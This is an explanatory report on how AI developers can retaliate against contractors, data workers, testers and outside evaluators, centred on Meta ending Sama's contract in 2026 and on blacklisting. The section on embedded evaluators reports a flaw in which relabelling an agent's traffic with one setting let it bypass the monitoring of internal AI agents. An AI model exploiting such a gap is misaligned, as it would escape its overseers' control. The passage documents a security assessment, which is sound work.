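# Retaliation by AI developers against contractors, testers and evaluators they do not employ

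## Who works on AI models without being employed by the developer, and what counts as retaliation

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta depend on many people they do not employ. Some write and grade the examples a model learns from. Others look for dangerous behaviour before a model is released, test the model afterwards, or check whether the developer's own safety work is sound. OpenAI alone has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. A non-employee is anyone who works on or tests a developer's models without an employment contract with that developer, including someone employed by one of its suppliers.

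Outsiders sometimes find something wrong and report it. Retaliation, or reprisal, means harming a person or an organisation because they raised or reported a concern. Against an employee, it usually means dismissal or some lesser harm to their job. An outsider has no job with the developer, but the developer can end their contract, close their account or withdraw their invitation to the next round of testing.

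### Five positions outside the firm

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert review commissioned by the state's governor, distinguishes between testing by the developer, by its contractors, and by third parties with no commercial ties to it. The report notes that even the third parties need access to the model and the developer's permission. They can therefore depend heavily on a developer that doesn't pay them.

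The first group is vendors' employees. A vendor is a firm that supplies labour or services to a developer, most often data annotation, which includes labelling images, writing sample conversations and rating a model's answers. These workers see the raw material, the grading instructions and many of the model's errors, but rarely the developer's decisions about release. The Communications Workers of America, a US union, describes data workers as the people "closest to the production of AI" and wants them to be able to organise without fear of breaching restrictive non-disclosure agreements. The vendor pays them to do the developer's work, so either firm can take the job away. The vendor can dismiss a worker, while the developer can ask for someone else on the project or stop using the vendor, which also takes work away from every colleague who did not speak up.

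Individual paid contractors have no employer between them and the developer, though many find their work through a platform. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* drew on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for one such platform, Outlier, and its competitors. Nearly all of them trained language models by writing prompts or evaluating outputs. Red-teamers, who probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, are the more expert contractors in this position. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported that OpenAI hired about 50 academics and specialists to test GPT-4, and that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months before its release. Most of those who spoke to Murgia were paid roughly $100 an hour. One of them, the chemist Andrew White, got the model to propose a new nerve agent. Another member of the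 team, Nathan Labenz, reports losing access to the model after taking concerns to an OpenAI board member.

A contractor depends on being offered the next task, so a platform can get rid of someone without terminating anything, by no longer offering them work. There is also no obvious person to complain to, because platform workers often lack line managers and union channels, according to a Thomson Reuters article on the treatment of data workers. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, cites reporting that one platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

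An unpaid tester may do much the same probing as a paid red-teamer, in return for early access to the model and some professional standing. The developer chooses which version the tester sees and provides the login. Only the developer can withdraw that login, and it owes the tester no fee when it does. People drafting rules can easily overlook unpaid testers, but *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a legislative proposal, names unpaid advisors and interns alongside contractors and subcontractors.

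Researchers who use an API account have a more distant relationship with the developer. An API is the interface through which a program sends prompts to a model and receives its answers, and an ordinary account shows researchers only what any paying customer sees after release. Some researchers pay for this access, while others use credits that developers and cloud companies give away, which may not last. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that every one relying on outside infrastructure faced a time limit. One benchmark, Uhura, ran on free OpenAI credits with no established terms of renewal, and another, IrokoBench, combined five short-term sources. None of the five capability-benchmarking projects in the sample documented computing access beyond the current project, although a benchmark is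 much less useful if nobody can rerun it on the next model. The provider can withdraw the account or credits, so when the provider is also the developer being tested, a researcher who reports a serious flaw could lose the access the study depends on.

The last group is the staff of evaluation organisations, also called third-party evaluators, which test a developer's models or review its safety practices from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, these evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. That is changing with embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors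 its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the flaws found was that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. The paper adds that staff interviews may reveal concerns that employees have not yet raised with management. An embedded evaluator may therefore know things that would greatly embarrass a developer.

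In November 2026 OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI covers the cost of computing, must approve each embedded member of staff beforehand, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce pays its evaluators' salaries. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, stress that evaluators in this position have no contractual relationship with the developer. The developer can still refuse them entry, and their own employer, if it badly wants the next engagement, has a motive to move a troublesome evaluator to other work. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for protection against both.

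### The three parts of retaliation

A claim of retaliation needs a disclosure, an adverse action and a causal link between them. Without all three, the treatment may still be unfair, but it is not retaliation.

The disclosure is the report of a concern to a supervisor, the developer's board, a regulator or the public. Whistleblower laws protect only some reports, known as protected disclosures, depending on what is reported, to whom and how. A data worker's disclosure is usually separate from their work, but an evaluator's or red-teamer's may be the work itself, since their job is to find faults. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, takes account of this by asking companies not to retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, discovering information or drawing unflattering conclusions.

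This part of the definition also leaves out cases where fear of reprisal influences an evaluator but no reprisal occurs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who worries about never being hired or invited back and writes a favourable report. Nobody has retaliated against this evaluator, because there was no disclosure to punish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same pressure on real assessors, whose access to future models depends on staying on good terms with developers. A count of known retaliation cases would miss this influence.

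An adverse action is the harmful step that a person complains of. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, lists discharging, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting and harassing, as well as discrimination "in any other manner". Most of these terms presuppose a job. The equivalents for outsiders are often omissions: the platform assigns no tasks, the developer lets a contract lapse at its end (a non-renewal), or an invitation never comes, in which case it is hard to establish when the action occurred.

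The action must also have happened because of the disclosure. The bill uses a contributing-factor test, so the report need only have played some part. A complaint followed by a loss of work is weak evidence of retaliation by itself. Outsiders also have difficulty showing that the decision-maker knew about the complaint, because a developer's safety team may have received it while a purchasing department, or a vendor's manager in another country, made the decision.

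Dismissal became the model case of retaliation in law partly because it is easier to see: it is clear who did it and when, the lost wages can be calculated, and a court can reverse it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, takes as its core example an employee who notices the employer breaking the law and reports it to the authorities. If the employer could then fire that person, others would keep quiet, and the guide treats the public's interest in enforcing the law as reason enough to interfere a little with freedom of contract. The remedies in the federal bill are suited to dismissal: reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages. An unpaid tester has no lost wages, so would receive no back pay. Reinstatement also makes little sense for an evaluator whose six-week pilot ended last spring, and the bill may not cover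 evaluators at all.

### Withdrawing what the developer was free not to give

Each reprisal open to a developer against outsiders withdraws a discretionary benefit, meaning something of value that the developer could lawfully have declined to give at the outset. Companies have no general duty to hire a particular annotation firm, hand out free credits or show an unreleased model to a critic. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that independent evaluation today "relies on the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028, but this does not oblige them to keep an auditor who was critical the year before.

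The contrast with employment is limited. Most American jobs are at-will, so an employer can generally end them for any reason or none, and whistleblower law is an exception to that freedom. Legislators have seldom made the same exception for expired credits. There is also a practical difference, because dismissing someone requires a manager to act and leaves a personnel record, while credits run out without anyone making a decision.

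What counts as retaliation depends partly on the contract. Thomson Reuters says that a good exit from a data supplier includes notice and transition support. Transluce says it will report publicly which access requests OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it calls its right to explain the limits of that work essential. Such terms create a record that would not otherwise exist, at least while the pilot lasts. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details, and Transluce's published terms do not require OpenAI to give reasons if the assessment does not go ahead.

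The table sets out the levers. Its column on notice is a judgement from published terms and reported practice, with no survey behind it.

| Position | Lever | What is lost | Notice usually given | Innocent explanation usually available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's employee | Developer drops the vendor, or asks it to replace the worker | Wages, often colleagues' wages too | Whatever the vendor's contract provides; the worker may hear late | Cost, poor quality, end of the project |
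| Individual paid contractor | Developer or platform stops offering tasks | Hourly income; early access, for red-teamers | Little or none | Broken work rules, low ratings, no more tasks |
| Unpaid tester | Developer withdraws the login or the invitation | Early access, professional standing | None | The testing round is over; a breach of confidentiality |
| Researcher with an API account | Provider suspends the account or lets credits lapse | The means to finish or repeat a study | Little for a suspension; an expiry date for credits | Breach of the usage policy; the grant ran out |
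| Staff of an evaluation organisation | Developer refuses access, rejects a staff member or omits the organisation next time | Access, future work, standing with the employer | None for a missing invitation | Security, scheduling, rotation of evaluators |

These cases are hard to judge because the explanations in the last column are often true. Cox reported that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their work for using AI to produce material meant to train AI, which is an ordinary quality complaint. Vendors also go out of business. Sama, which had worked for both Meta and OpenAI, is winding down and blames lawsuits, according to Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might have to rotate between successive reviews so that none grows too close to the developer, so a company that does not invite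 back a critical evaluator may be punishing the criticism or following that advice.

Confidentiality complicates matters further, because a developer can cite the report of a concern as a breach. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. An evaluator who publishes a finding over a developer's objection has made a disclosure that, in the developer's view, also breaks an agreement.

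In most of the documented disputes involving AI developers, the outsider points to an earlier complaint, and the developer points to a broken rule or a finished project. A stated reason that is not the real one is a pretext, but a developer's reason can be real without being the only one, so both accounts may be true under a contributing-factor test.

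## Ending a vendor's contract

Contracts for outsourced work usually give a client two ways to end them early. In a termination for cause, the client alleges a breach, and the vendor normally gets a chance to fix the problem or dispute it. A termination for convenience clause lets a party end the contract without alleging fault. The client only has to give the notice the contract requires and pay for finished work. Because the client doesn't have to give a reason in writing, a court may later find no document that records one.

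A developer can get much the same result as termination by declining to renew the contract, pausing the work while the contract stays in force, or cutting the volume. Vendors often bill by the hour or the item, so unless the contract guarantees a minimum, the client can reduce its orders to almost nothing without ending the contract. Outsiders have trouble telling these actions apart. When Meta left the data-labelling firm Sama in April 2026, Sama announced a "formal notice" ending a "major engagement", while The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, wrote that Meta had "decided not to renew" the contract.

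Clients often leave vendors for reasons unrelated to anyone speaking out. In June 2025 OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI, a large data vendor, and Google was reportedly planning to cut ties too. Fortune (2025) mentioned no worker's complaint and linked these moves to Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale, which raised fears that Meta would learn about its rivals' models.

### From the client's notice to the worker's redundancy

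Vendors tend to hire for a particular client. Techweez (2026) reported that most of the workers who lost their jobs at Sama in 2026 held positions that existed only for the Meta contract. When a client leaves, the vendor loses the money for these workers' wages and must either find them other projects or lay them off.

How many workers a vendor can move to other projects after losing a contract depends on the size of the loss. In early 2022, Sama dropped an OpenAI project that employed roughly three dozen people. Most of them moved to lower-paying work, and others lost their jobs (Vota 2026, *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*). Meta's business with Sama, which dated from 2017, was far larger, with about 1,500 staff on the original labelling contract, and Sama could not absorb a loss of that size.

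When a developer ends a vendor's contract, the legal question between the two companies is whether the developer gave proper notice, while the question between the vendor and its staff is whether their work has really gone. *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (Techweez, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Kenya's employment court ruled that an employer must prove a job truly became unnecessary before dismissing someone as redundant. Restructuring alone is not enough (Ndege, 2026, *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs*). That test is demanding for a company reshuffling its departments, but a vendor holding a termination letter from its biggest client should find it much easier to meet.

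When an AI developer ends a vendor's contract and the vendor's workers lose their jobs, the developer has dismissed nobody, and the vendor can truthfully say that it no longer has the work. Neither point addresses why the developer ended the contract. If it did mean to punish someone, it may never have to defend that decision to the people who lost their jobs.

The vendor's explanation may not cover everyone, though. TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* quotes a statement from Sama that "a significant number" of the 1,108 people it laid off were on the terminated work. The others might reasonably ask why Meta's departure made their jobs unnecessary, but their claim would be against Sama and would concern redundancy, so the case still would not examine Meta's motive.

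These jobs were valuable to the people who held them. Vota describes a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to Sama's delivery centre earned 37% more per month than the comparison group. Those who received only training showed no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years.

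### Meta and Sama, February to April 2026

Sama's staff in Nairobi labelled images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what a wearer sees. In late February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with some of these workers, who described footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank details. The reporters wrote that one man, whom they met at a Nairobi hotel, "could lose everything" if his employer found out, according to the extract in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026). Another worker told them, "If you start asking questions, you are gone." Sama's contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

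Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, that its privacy policy explains this, and that it filters the data first. On 4 March, two consumers, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, brought a US class action against Meta and Luxottica of America, which makes the glasses (Gioino, *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, 2026). The UK's data protection regulator also wrote to Meta in early March. Meta paused its work with Sama that month, according to *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026), an item in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

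Meta then gave Sama formal notice that it was ending the contract. Sama tried to talk Meta out of it and failed. On 16 April, just under seven weeks after the newspapers' story, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta must have made its decision earlier, but Sama said only that it had "recently" received the notice.

Several outlets, including The Next Web, reported that the workers had six days' warning. The Standard expected the layoffs at the end of April, which would mean about two weeks' warning. According to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, Sama said it was following section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which governs notice to employees and the authorities.

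The parties' explanations come mostly from statements to the BBC, which Landymore quotes at length in *Meta Had the Worst Possible Response*. Meta said it ended the work because Sama "don't meet our standards", but did not name the standards or say when it had assessed Sama against them. Sama replied that it had consistently met Meta's operational, security and quality requirements, and added, "At no point were we notified of any failure to meet those standards". Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who had spoken to people on the glasses project, alleged that Meta wanted to stop workers from talking, and suggested that the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta has not answered that allegation.

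Meta and Sama may both be telling the truth. A client that ends a contract under a convenience clause does not have to warn the vendor about poor work, so Meta could have been dissatisfied without sending Sama a complaint. The contract is not public, and neither company has said which clause Meta used.

Sama also sounded much calmer at first. On the day of the notices, its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said that "client programmes evolve" and called this standard in the industry. A vendor looking for new customers has good reason not to criticize an old one in public, so her statement is weak evidence that Sama thought the decision was fair.

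Wambalo's allegation and Meta's explanation could both be true. If the standard Sama missed was confidentiality, because its workers had described a client's data to journalists, then Meta would have ended the contract over the workers' disclosures, and its statement would still be accurate. Until Meta names the standard, its statement does little to rebut the charge of retaliation.

### What the timing can support

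Many people have inferred retaliation from the order of events. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* describes the firings as "potential retaliation" because they came after workers spoke out. The entry also attributes the disclosures to more than 1,100 workers, but that is the number who lost their jobs, not the number who talked to reporters.

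The seven-week gap makes coincidence less likely, because Meta had kept buying data labelling from Sama through years of lawsuits and bad publicity over content moderation, then left soon after this story. A routine cost decision could still have fallen in the same weeks by chance.

Timing is much less useful for choosing among explanations that all begin with the newspapers' story, because each predicts a pause in March and an exit in April. Meta may have wanted to punish the disclosure or discourage others. It may have inspected Sama because of the story and found real failings. Or it may have wanted distance from a growing legal problem, as HapaKenya (2026) hints by connecting the termination to legal and regulatory pressure.

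In the last possibility, Meta would have ended the contract because of what the workers disclosed, but without wishing to hurt anyone. Many people would call that self-protection, though it might still count as retaliation if a law with a contributing-factor test applied.

The pause might be more informative than the termination. A company that suspends work to investigate would normally question the vendor and record what it found. Sama denies receiving any notice of failure, which counts against the theory that the pause was for an investigation, but only Sama has given that account, and it had a reputation to protect.

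The following evidence would help to separate reprisal from a decision about quality, privacy or cost.

| Evidence | Would point to reprisal | Would point to another reason | Public so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and quality scores from before the story | Good results and no warnings | Repeated failures or written complaints | Sama says it met every standard; Meta has given no details |
| Date when Meta first discussed leaving | After the story | Before the story | Unknown |
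| Meta's internal messages | Concern about who talked and how to stop it | Discussion of error rates, data handling or price | None |
| Destination of the work | Another vendor gets the same footage under the same rules | Meta filters the footage better or stops human review | Unknown |
| Treatment of comparable vendors | Firms with similar faults and quieter staff keep their contracts | Meta drops every firm with those faults | Too little to compare |
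| Competing bids | No cheaper offer until after the decision | A cheaper offer already under discussion | Unknown |

If Meta's concern was privacy, it would be especially useful to know where the work went. Meta supplied the footage and said that it had filtered it, while workers reported that faces sometimes remained visible, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Sama* entry. Changing vendors would not fix the filter, so it would make sense as a privacy measure only if Sama had mishandled the footage after receiving it, which nobody has publicly alleged in any detail. This footage may not even have been part of the work that ended, since Tech-ish noted at the time that neither company had said it was.

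Four contractors who worked on Meta projects through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr offer a partial comparison. In 2025 they told Business Insider that they saw unredacted personal data more often on those projects than on similar ones for other clients (Fortune, 2025). If Meta kept using both platforms, then vendors do not always lose their contracts when their workers talk to the press. But Meta had just invested billions in Outlier's owner, Scale AI, which gave it an unusually strong reason to keep Outlier, so Alignerr would be the better comparison.

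### What has happened since

The official inquiries so far concern privacy. The UK regulator asked Meta how it processes and reviews footage from the glasses, and Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation. Neither appears to have published a finding. The American class action accuses Meta of false advertising for marketing the glasses as "designed for privacy". None of the three addresses why 1,108 people lost their jobs, though any of them could uncover documents about Meta's dealings with Sama.

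The cases closest to the workers' position concern Sama's earlier content moderation work, in which its staff screened Facebook posts. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that nearly 200 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama, and that Kenya's Court of Appeal has ruled that Meta can be sued there even though it never employed them. They are seeking $1.6 billion, and the case was still open when Sama announced the layoffs, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Thirty former moderators have brought a separate claim for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who disobeyed, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

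Perrigo reported Sama's liquidation on 9 November, and the company may soon have no money to pay the workers laid off in April, so the appeal ruling could matter a lot to them. A former employee who won a case against Sama would have to compete with its other creditors. Sama's files probably also contain its side of any correspondence about standards, and a company in liquidation may not preserve them well.

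Later that month the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on African technology, called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. In a statement covered by Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, it argued that the present model leaves workers to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits stays uninvolved.

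### An earlier ending, in 2023

Meta and Sama had been through a similar dispute before. In January 2023, less than a year after TIME published moderators' accounts of trauma, low pay and alleged union busting at Sama, the company stopped moderating content for Facebook and cut about 200 jobs. Sama blamed the economic climate, and Meta said that it respected "Sama's decision". TIME reported that Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal organisation supporting a former moderator's lawsuit, called it Meta's decision to "ax" the contract.

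According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the moderators' lawyers argued that the redundancies were meant to penalise workers for organising and speaking up, and that Sama had never issued a redundancy notice. They also alleged that Meta told the replacement vendor, Majorel, not to hire former Sama staff, which would be blacklisting.

Here too, Meta's motive may have been cost rather than retaliation. Majorel reportedly paid its workers even less than Sama did, according to The Signals Network's *Facebook content moderator company quits as it faces Meta lawsuit from whistleblower*, and a cheaper supplier would have appealed to Meta whether or not anyone had complained.

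The two episodes are not convincing evidence of a pattern. Sama's workers spoke to the press both times and lost their jobs afterwards, but in the first case the job losses came about eleven months later. Both cases also involve the same client and vendor, whose relationship had many other problems. Showing a pattern would require cases from more vendors, including some that kept their contracts after their workers spoke out.

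### What other vendors learn

Other vendors will draw much the same lesson whatever Meta's motive was. Some of Sama's staff talked to journalists in February, Sama lost its largest contract by April, and it was liquidating by November. Sama blames lawsuits for its collapse, so the interviews were hardly the only cause. Even so, a manager whose firm relies on one or two developers has a strong reason to keep staff away from reporters, and may do so even if the client doesn't ask.

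In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator employed by Sama, led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to form a union. Sama suspended him in August, within about five months of his starting the job, and then dismissed him. The Mail & Guardian reported that Sama's letter accused him of bullying and intimidating colleagues, and of putting the relationship with Facebook "at great risk". Sama maintains that it fired him for bullying. The letter shows that Sama counted its client's likely reaction among its complaints against Motaung, but it is not evidence that Facebook asked for the dismissal.

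Most moderators would not speak on the record because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Many came from other African countries on work permits tied to their jobs, so they could also lose the right to stay in Kenya if they were dismissed. A mass layoff adds pressure from colleagues to stay quiet, because someone on a project with a thousand others now has to consider that giving an interview might lead to everyone losing their jobs.

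A vendor could instead treat its staff well enough that they have less to expose, or bargain for longer notice and a guaranteed minimum of work. Sama's backers in international development might have pushed for those contract terms. Vota complains that neither the Rockefeller Foundation nor the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, accounted for the risk of a client leaving. But a firm that gets much of its income from Meta is in a poor position to demand better terms from Meta, whereas it needs only its own employees' signatures for a stricter non-disclosure agreement.

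## Blacklisting across firms and platforms

Blacklisting makes it harder for a worker who has lost a contract to find another. Someone keeps or shares a record that leads other firms, or other parts of the same firm, to refuse the person work. The worker sees only a series of rejections, which are hard to recognize as blacklisting because most rejections have ordinary causes.

### Who writes the entry and who reads it

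A recruiter, a purchasing manager or a platform's fraud team can use an internal do-not-engage flag to mark someone as ineligible for future work, and colleagues who later consider that person will see it. Firms have good reasons to flag some people, such as those who sold their login or falsified their hours. But a short label can stay on file after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, so a manager who never heard about a complaint may still turn the person down. The person might learn of the flag from an indiscreet recruiter or by requesting their own data.

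A developer can also tell a vendor to keep certain people off its work, and the vendor's recruiters then apply the rule. The developer can do this in a phone call without naming anyone, since an instruction such as "nobody from the previous vendor" excludes hundreds of people. Those people may notice if they compare their rejections, but searching the vendor's files for any one applicant's name could turn up nothing.

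A record shared between firms does the most damage, because the person listed can't escape it by changing employer. A manager at one firm writes the entry, and managers at other firms consult it, either directly or through a go-between who holds the files. The person listed has usually never dealt with the go-between, and so doesn't know whom to ask about the record. An insider, a journalist or a regulator usually has to reveal it.

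### The allegation against Meta and Majorel

In March 2023, as Majorel was taking over Sama's moderation work for Facebook, 43 of Sama's moderators sued Sama, Majorel, and Meta's American and Irish companies in Kenya's employment court. More than 130 others joined later. Like Sama's data annotators, whose work for Meta ended in 2026, the moderators worked for a client through a vendor, though they did not train AI models.

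The workers from Sama claimed that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Their lawyers also said that Majorel had explicitly told its recruiters to avoid candidates from Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

*Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), an interim ruling published by Kenya Law, describes thin evidence of blacklisting. The moderators said they had applied to Majorel and received messages giving their time at Sama as the reason for refusal. One of them, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, swore that Majorel had declined to hire her, and she produced an email. Majorel replied that the email only acknowledged her application, and that the whole claim rested on rumours and unverifiable documents. Meta said it had no involvement in its vendors' recruitment. The ruling mentions no written instruction from Meta to Majorel.

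Sama told the court that Meta had asked it to keep moderating until the end of March so that the new provider could finish setting up. Meta was therefore coordinating the handover and could easily have passed on a hiring rule, but this does not show that it did.

On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya prohibited Meta and Majorel, until the full hearing, from rejecting qualified moderators because they had worked through Sama. He granted the order because Majorel did not seem to oppose it and because the terms were "a declaration of the law", which already required fair treatment in recruitment. The order was not a finding that blacklisting had happened. He also barred all four companies from retaliating against moderators for suing.

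The judge made these decisions without much of Meta's and Majorel's sworn evidence. He had struck out Meta's affidavit, which was dated a month after it was filed, and two of Majorel's, because the lawyer who witnessed them had no current practising certificate. Both companies could still argue their case.

Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, MyJoyOnline reported. The Court of Appeal issued two judgments on 20 September 2024. In one, Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the judges let the case against Meta continue and left the question of who employed the moderators for trial. In the other, they set aside Ongaya's orders on working conditions because he had in effect written a final judgment at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The recruitment order was probably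 set aside too, because it came from the same ruling and Sama had asked the court to dismiss the moderators' whole application.

Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the ruling without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Ngugi still described the dispute as ongoing in mid-November. No court has found that Meta or Majorel blacklisted anyone.

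The final judgment may also leave open whether Meta gave the instruction. According to Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators' petition sought no remedy against Majorel for the alleged discrimination. If he is right, the trial judge could decide everything about the redundancies without ruling on the instruction.

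### The Consulting Association's card index

Blacklisting is far better documented in the UK construction industry. From 1993 to 2009, a small organisation called the Consulting Association kept files on building workers for the large contractors that funded it. Its chief officer, Ian Kerr, had worked for the Economic League, an older body that vetted workers for employers.

When a manager at a member firm thought a worker was a troublemaker, the firm sent Kerr's office a note, and the office added it to the worker's card with a code for the firm that had supplied it. Hiring firms sent in applicants' names, and Kerr's staff checked them against the index. If a name matched, Kerr telephoned a contact at the firm and told them what was on the card, and the applicant didn't get the job. Firms paid an annual fee of about £3,000, plus £2.20 for each name. Many entries concerned union activity,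 and some recorded complaints about safety on building sites.

The system came to light through a June 2008 article in *The Guardian* by Phil Chamberlain about blacklisting in construction, which led the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to investigate. In February 2009 its investigators searched Kerr's office in Droitwich and seized an index of 3,213 names. The regulator identified 44 firms that had used the service. It sent enforcement notices to 14 of them and fined none. A court fined Kerr £5,000, but only for failing to register as a holder of personal data. Several large contractors apologised and settled workers' claims in 2016.

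Parliament had meanwhile approved the Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010. These forbid anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a list of union members, or of people who have taken part in union activities, if its purpose is to help employers or employment agencies discriminate against them. Someone who loses work because of such a list can go to an employment tribunal. If the facts suggest a breach, the employer has to disprove it. A successful claimant normally receives at least £5,000.

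The regulations cover only lists about union membership or activity, so they would not protect red-teamers if British AI firms shared a list of those who had reported dangerous models. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers extend the ban to lists that were not compiled to discriminate but are later used that way, though the lists must still concern union membership or activity. The EU's whistleblower directive, by contrast, explicitly prohibits blacklisting as a form of retaliation.

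Dave Smith, an engineer with a long file at the Consulting Association, sued Carillion, a large contractor. Carillion accepted for the purposes of the case that one of its companies had harmed him because of his union and safety activities. Smith still lost, because he had worked through an employment agency and had no contract with Carillion. The Court of Appeal upheld that result in 2015. Smith sued under older employment law, but an AI contractor who works through a vendor or staffing agency could face the same objection.

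### Why AI work is exposed

There is no publicly documented case of AI developers, vendors or data-work platforms sharing a blacklist of people who raised concerns. The construction industry's blacklist files stayed secret for 16 years, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no such list exists.

The structure of the industry would make informal blacklisting easy. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and the large data vendors often work for several of them at once. Scale AI had OpenAI, Google and Meta as clients in 2025, so an internal flag at Scale could have shut a worker out of projects for all three, much as a shared blacklist would, without anyone at those companies knowing. Mergers can widen the reach of a vendor's records. For example, Teleperformance, another outsourcing company, bought Majorel in 2023.

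People in this work also tend to know one another. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT uniting, and in May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union. Recruiters in Nairobi presumably talk to each other as well. Red-teamers and evaluators are a much smaller group, and many get work through personal recommendation. A single remark that someone is "difficult" could lose that person an engagement and leave no record. The same contacts also help workers compare rejections and notice a pattern.

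Large technology companies have secretly coordinated on hiring before. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel and others agreed not to approach one another's staff, and the US Department of Justice took action against them in 2010. They wanted to stop rivals from poaching their employees rather than to punish critics, but their agreements lasted for years before outsiders learned of them. However, a developer that is short of experts has a reason to hire someone a rival dislikes, and any agreement not to could break competition law.

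Data-work platforms can exclude a worker more quickly by deactivating their account. Platforms commonly check identity documents, so a worker who loses one account can't simply open another and is locked out of every client's projects on that platform. Platforms often give only a general reference to their rules, or no reason at all. Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a detailed explanation would help cheats avoid detection.

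Deactivation may also be unrelated to anything the worker did. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya and shut out everyone there. A worker who complains about a project and loses access a week later therefore can't tell whether the cause was the complaint, a fraud filter or a business decision affecting the whole country.

The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to apply, requires platforms to give written reasons when an automated system makes or supports a decision to suspend or close an account. The rule covers self-employed people and online work, but not people working outside the EU, for example in Nairobi.

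### Requesting the file

Data protection law can let people look for a blacklist entry without suing. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organisation must normally answer within a month, and must also disclose who received the data and any information it has about where the data came from. The UK has kept much the same right, and Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 includes a right of access. California's privacy law covers contractors and job applicants at larger businesses, but most other American states with such laws exclude people in their capacity as workers.

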